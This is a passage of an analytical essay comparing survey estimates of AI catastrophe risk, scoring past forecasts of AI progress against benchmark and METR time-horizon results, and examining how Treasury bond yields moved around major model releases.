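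The chances of small and large disasters could move in opposite directions. Some forecasters expected early warning events to bring in protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a demonstration that made a minor disaster look more likely would have a mixed effect on the risk of a major one. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out, but it suggests that governments may act sooner than many of the forecasters expected.

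Even the 10% estimate isn't an estimate of existential risk. The panel's definition includes disasters from which civilisation might recover, and it leaves out a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths, which Christiano would also count as a catastrophe.

### The people who worry most

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field agreed to publish their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Several added that some forms of disempowerment might not be bad, for instance if AI systems ran the world but preserved human values.

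The medians from all these groups are hard to compare, because hardly any two groups answered the same question:

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | Spring 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
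| Concerned participants in the same project | Spring 2023 | The same | 20% |
| AI experts on the panel, assuming slow progress | Spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts on the panel, assuming rapid progress | Spring 2026 | The same | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Much of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 estimates in the table comes from who answered, so the table is not good evidence that concern rose. People who think AI is safe, or that AGI is a century away, rarely become leaders in AI safety. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is a more extreme example. Their mean estimate before anyone spoke was 50.5%, but they had chosen to spend their time on the subject, and they were asked about unimpeded AI development.

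The AI safety leaders also gave dates for AGI, which they defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median date for a 50% chance was 2033. Leaders with earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of risk, as expected under the slower-progress reading, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates, and with 59 people the true correlation could plausibly be zero. The correlation is weak partly because the leaders disagreed little about timing. The middle half of their dates ran from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%.

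## How past readings of AI progress have fared

Nobody can check these groups' estimates of catastrophe yet, but enough time has passed to check some of the many smaller predictions people have made about AI. Those predictions matter to Davis's question because anyone who routinely discounts impressive results is in effect predicting that AI will improve more slowly than its demonstrations suggest.

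### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results that AI went on to achieve:

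| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had expected AI to win an olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*.

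If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But most of them came from the same general improvement in language models, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence against the superforecasters than to four. The olympiad result alone is less than 4 times as probable under the experts' forecasts.

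The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the participants weren't equally pessimistic about every new technology.

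Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Even their median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't beat that rule.

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey forecast progress up to 2022 acceptably well. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* found the 2022 survey much worse, because respondents put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Another possibility is that progress sped up and forecasters were slow to notice. *Language models surprised us* reports that experts sometimes still underestimated progress after AI had beaten their benchmark forecasts in 2022.

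### Accuracy and risk

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Given this result, nobody can use the tournament to argue that the better forecasters have sided with the worriers or with the sceptics. A correlation between skill and concern could still exist but not show up here, because thirty-eight questions, on subjects from hydrogen to nuclear weapons, measure skill only roughly.

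More basically, someone who was right about AI progress isn't necessarily right about risk, because the two are separate estimates. Suppose an optimist sees an 80% chance of powerful AI by 2050 and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it comes, while a pessimist sees a 20% chance of powerful AI and a 50% risk if it comes. The overall risk of catastrophe from powerful AI arriving by 2050 is then 0.8% by the optimist's estimates and 10% by the pessimist's.

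If powerful AI then arrives, the optimist forecast progress better, because the optimist thought it four times as likely as the pessimist did. But the optimist's estimate of the risk rises only to 1%, while the pessimist's rises to 50%, and the arrival of powerful AI is no evidence about which figure is correct. The disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was also mostly about what would follow powerful AI, which both sides expected.

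More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### Todd's eighteen months

The tournament's forecasts predate the AI systems most people have used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored later ones, including his own. These are some of the results:

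| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
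| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI's abilities than most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so the typical panellist's benchmark forecasts were even less accurate. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

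In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would settle about halfway between the old and new pace, but it continued at the new pace. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Low scores on a hard test made AI look further from success than it was. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

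Such lists make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A predicted date of 2054 can prove too late at any time before then, but it can't prove too early until 2054 has passed. A list of milestones reached by 2026 therefore includes many that people expected later, but leaves out those that will take longer than people expect. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and they were mostly too low as well.

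Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but they underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. They expected more from AI by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, so the common underestimates of AI were avoidable.

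### Forecasts that aged within weeks

Wave 8 of the panel's survey asked about METR's time horizon measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on software tasks, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work.

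When wave 8 of the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that most of the growth experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

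The longer-range forecasts now look doubtful too. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May figure. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have passed eight hours in October 2026, and at a third of that pace it would do so in 2027.

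The same panellists put AGI much further away. Wave 8 defined it as a commercially available system that beats strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates may still be right, because coding tests cover very little of the work in that definition.

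People who followed the measure closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

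These figures are much less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks METR was using took people 16 hours or longer. METR therefore had to add longer tasks before it could measure newer models properly.

Equal multiples on METR's scale aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This gives observers some reason to discount the early part of the trend, but it also makes the later gains more impressive.

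### When forecasts ran too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need them. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes his explanation that hospitals did more scans as AI made reading them cheaper. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. There are now about a hundred approved AI systems for reading scans, so he was more accurate about the technology than about what hospitals would do with it.

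Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but finds the lack of economic and social disruption puzzling. Todd and most other forecasters were too cautious about the technology, but they were roughly right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

The most prominent fast forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as the scenario, which makes it too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts. It was too low on revenue, projecting an annualised $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Zvi also puts the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's research several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that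 METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support him on how capable agents are, since its agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, while METR's tests suggested a time horizon of about a week. Part of the gap exists because real work depends on background knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require. But the agents' success rate had doubled since March, so the lower level isn't evidence that progress has stalled.

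Marcus raised a similar objection after the May result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the most quoted time horizon requires success only half the time and covers only software. Both criticisms are correct, and METR makes much the same points in its own explanation. However, Marcus had also wrongly dismissed a forecast about mathematics that came true.

### The critics of AlphaStar

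Orthonormal's description of AlphaStar has held up well. The program's one apparent strategic discovery was to build more workers than professionals do, so that early raids hurt it less. By one spectator's count, professionals then played 1,003 games in a leading Korean competition without anyone copying the idea for that purpose.

The broader claims about what AI could not do fared worse, some very quickly. One commenter wrote that nobody had any idea how to make a program reason about the state of a simulated world. That same month, DeepMind published MuZero, which did this by learning its own model of a game and using it to plan ahead. It matched the company's best program at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. MuZero did not play StarCraft, where hidden information makes this kind of planning harder.

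Orthonormal's central claim, that known methods of reinforcement learning could never produce genuine causal reasoning, lasted longer. In 2020 orthonormal extended this criticism to GPT-3, and other readers easily saw the same weakness when they played with the model. Orthonormal also doubted that any article about the current state of AI would still be timely a year later.

By 2026 the claim was hard to maintain. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent can't do this reliably without working out what a change will cause. Developers still build such agents by training networks to imitate human text and then applying reinforcement learning, though on a far larger scale than in 2019. This fits Christiano's view that causal reasoning is a computation that networks can learn in training. A defender of orthonormal could reply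 that the missing idea was getting models to write out their reasoning before answering. On either account, AI systems overcame the obstacle in about six years.

AlphaStar carried out plans superbly but was poor at choosing them, and AI models still have a similar weakness. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An observer in 2026 can reasonably conclude that AI lacks good research judgement, but the AlphaStar critics' experience is a reason not to assume that this will remain true for long.

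### General and particular discounts

Since 2022, people who assumed that AI was less advanced than its demonstrations suggested have usually underestimated what came next. Individual demonstrations are still worth checking, as Thomas Bloom did with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

The history weakens a premise of the slower-progress reading. An observer who learns that a result was staged should return to roughly their earlier estimate. But if that estimate came from the usual sources, such as surveys of researchers or panels of superforecasters, it probably understated the pace of progress. The observer may then have reason to expect AGI sooner than they did before the announcement, even though the result was staged. How much sooner is hard to say, since forecasters who have underestimated progress for years may overcorrect.

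These errors also don't show how dangerous AGI would be. Someone who now expects faster progress should raise their estimate of the risk if they accept the panel's figures for catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. But how accurately forecasters predicted benchmarks and time horizons gives little reason to accept or reject those figures.

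## How bond prices move when new models are released

Some economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from government bond prices, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future, while most people who answer a survey about AI lose nothing if they are wrong.

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A US Treasury bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, and its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until the government repays it. If a bond will pay $100 in ten years and costs $68 now, the yield is about 4%. Yields fall when prices rise, so if demand pushes the price up to $71, the yield falls to about 3.5%. The real interest rate is the yield after inflation. The government also sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly.

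### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that real interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, whether for better or worse. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to die before then. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

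The simplest version of this theory is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, which includes the risk that they won't live to spend their savings. The term σ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, which is fairly normal. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises growth above 30% a year, and growth of 30% would give a real rate of 31%. An extra 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point to the real rate.

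Uncertainty, by contrast, pushes interest rates down. Someone who doesn't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution, because savings would be worth most to them if they lost their job. News that raises expected growth can therefore still lower interest rates if it also makes the future uncertain enough.

Chow and colleagues also describe cases where fast growth would leave rates unchanged. If people care only about having more than their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. Extinction risk would still raise rates in these cases. One reader doubted that this risk would make people save less, since a sensible person facing a likely disaster plans for the chance of surviving it. The theory needs only the weaker claim that people save less for a future they are less likely to see. But it also assumes that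 investors think about extinction when they decide how much to save, and many may not.

In a January 2023 post that later became a paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) favoured the view that it was unlikely, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough since then to make it more plausible than it seemed in 2023 that investors were underestimating it too.

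Rates have risen too. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this was still far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%. He suspected the rise came more from central banks fighting inflation than from AI.

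### Thirty release dates

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields change around the release of new models. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many of these periods overlapped, and the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases.

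Long-term Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. A fall of that size adds about 1% to the price of a ten-year bond. TIPS yields also fell. The declines usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers sometimes get a model early. Andrews had thought any effect would probably come from rising expectations of growth. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* quotes him calling the fall "very, very surprising".

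Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall around 30 release dates might be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test. They picked 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each year as the real releases, measured how yields changed around those days, and repeated this 5,000 times. For ten-year Treasury bonds over the full period, 2% of the random sets showed a bigger fall than the real dates did. Doubling this, because a surprisingly large rise would also have counted as a finding, gives a p-value of 4%.

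However, the researchers tested many maturities, which made it more likely that one result would look impressive by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 13% for the full period and 4% for a shorter period of 15 trading days on either side.

The permutation test also assumes that release dates are random within each year, although one company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test avoids this assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Its corrected p-values were 15% for the full period and 8% for the shorter one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that yields fall in the weeks around a release, but weaker evidence that the fall lasts.

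### Bigger falls when AGI looked closer

The finding most relevant to Davis's question comes from combining bond yields with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. For one Metaculus question, users predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a demanding conversation test, do well on tests of knowledge and control a robot. Andrews and Farboodi found that the median forecast moved earlier around 17 model releases and later around 13.

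Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date closer. The corrected p-value for these was below 1% over the shorter period and 4% over the full one. The changes around the other 13 were small enough to be chance.

A clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, particularly when the second group is smaller. The researchers therefore also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings agreed quite well over the shorter period, with a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds, but the researchers found no reliable relationship over the full period.

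Oddly, yields didn't rise when the forecast date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news about AI in other respects. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise.

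On the slower-progress reading, a release that brings AGI closer should raise existential risk. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, greater fear of extinction should then raise bond yields, but yields fell.

### Why this doesn't show that AI looked safer

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to work out what change in beliefs could explain the fall. They looked at the interest rates implied by TIPS for years more than a decade ahead, which fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release. In the model, these rates fall by one point for each point drop in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, and by two points for each point drop in expected yearly growth. The fall could therefore reflect a drop of about 0.098 points in that probability, a drop of about 0.049 points in expected growth, or some of each. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates more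 at longer horizons, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of this.

In this model, an extreme outcome is anything that makes bond payments worthless, such as extinction or an economy so productive that everybody could have whatever they wanted. If a release led investors to raise their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction by 0.05 points and lower their estimate for such abundance by 0.148 points, the total would still fall by the required 0.098 points. Lower expected growth could also explain the whole fall in yields with no change in the probability of extinction.

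Another of their tests shows that a change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't be the only cause. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one both pay out in 20 years. If the chance that an extreme outcome makes them worthless by then drops from 10% to 5%, both become about 5.6% more valuable, and the ratio of their prices stays the same. But around the model releases, the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-protected ones at long maturities. Expectations of inflation may also have changed.

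The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the drop in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.93 percentage points. Unless that probability also rose between releases, investors in 2022 must have put it at at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade. It seems unlikely that bond traders thought extinction or limitless wealth was that probable before most of them had used a chatbot. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

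Even if investors worried about existential risk, the effect on bond yields would be hard to detect. By the estimates of experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid AI progress adds 1.6 points to the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.02 points a year. If all of these catastrophes were extinctions, yields would rise by about 0.02 points. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall of just 0.01 points in expected growth would cancel out that rise.

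### What shorter periods show

Some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, point out that a lot of other economic news arrives in the weeks around a release, so they measured changes only from the day before each release to the day after, for 26 release dates up to September 2025. They also corrected the date of one Google release by seven weeks.

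Ten-year TIPS yields still fell by a total of about one percentage point over these short periods, or roughly 0.04 points per release. Christensen and Rudebusch mainly wanted to estimate the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, so they removed the extra return that investors demand for risk. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total around AI releases, about a tenth of the 2.93 points in Andrews and Farboodi's model. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to take the larger one literally.

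Christensen and Rudebusch leave open why yields fell around model releases. But the natural rate rose by about one percentage point overall after 2020, so the increase came at other times. AI news could still have contributed to it, since investors also learn about AI from company results, rumours and their own use of it.

### Explanations that involve no extra pessimism

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Several economists have proposed explanations for how good news about AI could lower yields even when investors expect more growth.

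If AI mainly enriches shareholders, and they save more of any extra income than other people do, the supply of savings grows and interest rates fall. Workers who expect AI to reduce their wages may also want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Maresca advises caution about using long-term bond yields to infer what investors expect from AI. A year earlier, his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found the reverse. In that model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and expecting this raises interest rates beforehand. Because reasonable assumptions can produce such different results, a fall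 in yields is weak evidence about expected growth and even weaker evidence about safety.

Government finances offer another explanation. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue a lot and public spending only a little, making government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and, if investors took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 points. On these figures, investors would need to expect only about 0.014 points of extra growth for yields to fall by 0.1 points, a far smaller change in beliefs than Andrews and Farboodi's model requires. The benefit would shrink if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did after the boom of the late 1990s.

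If Treasury bonds had become safer, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance around the releases, although five-year yields did fall. Safer bonds are also a hard way to explain the drop in Christensen and Rudebusch's natural rate, because Christensen and Rudebusch tried to remove changes in risk from that rate. But the drop was about a quarter to a third of the fall in ten-year TIPS yields, so safer government debt could still account for some of the rest.

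### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the trained model to itself and sells access. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed-weight and 23 open-weight releases, using the 15 trading days before and after each one. Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed-weight releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open-weight ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open-weight releases is less certain because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

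Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This is in tension with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, but the samples differ. Among closed-weight releases alone, Björkegren's estimates suggest larger falls when the forecast moved earlier, though they are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish their models' weights, the pattern held but became less statistically significant.

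People who worry about AI risk often consider open-weight models more dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model after its release. If investors agreed, fear of extinction could explain why yields rose around open-weight releases. But open-weight models also let many more companies build their own AI products, and companies that borrow to do this push interest rates up. Björkegren's data can't separate these explanations. The Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so changes in the expected date of AGI can't by themselves explain why yields moved in opposite directions.
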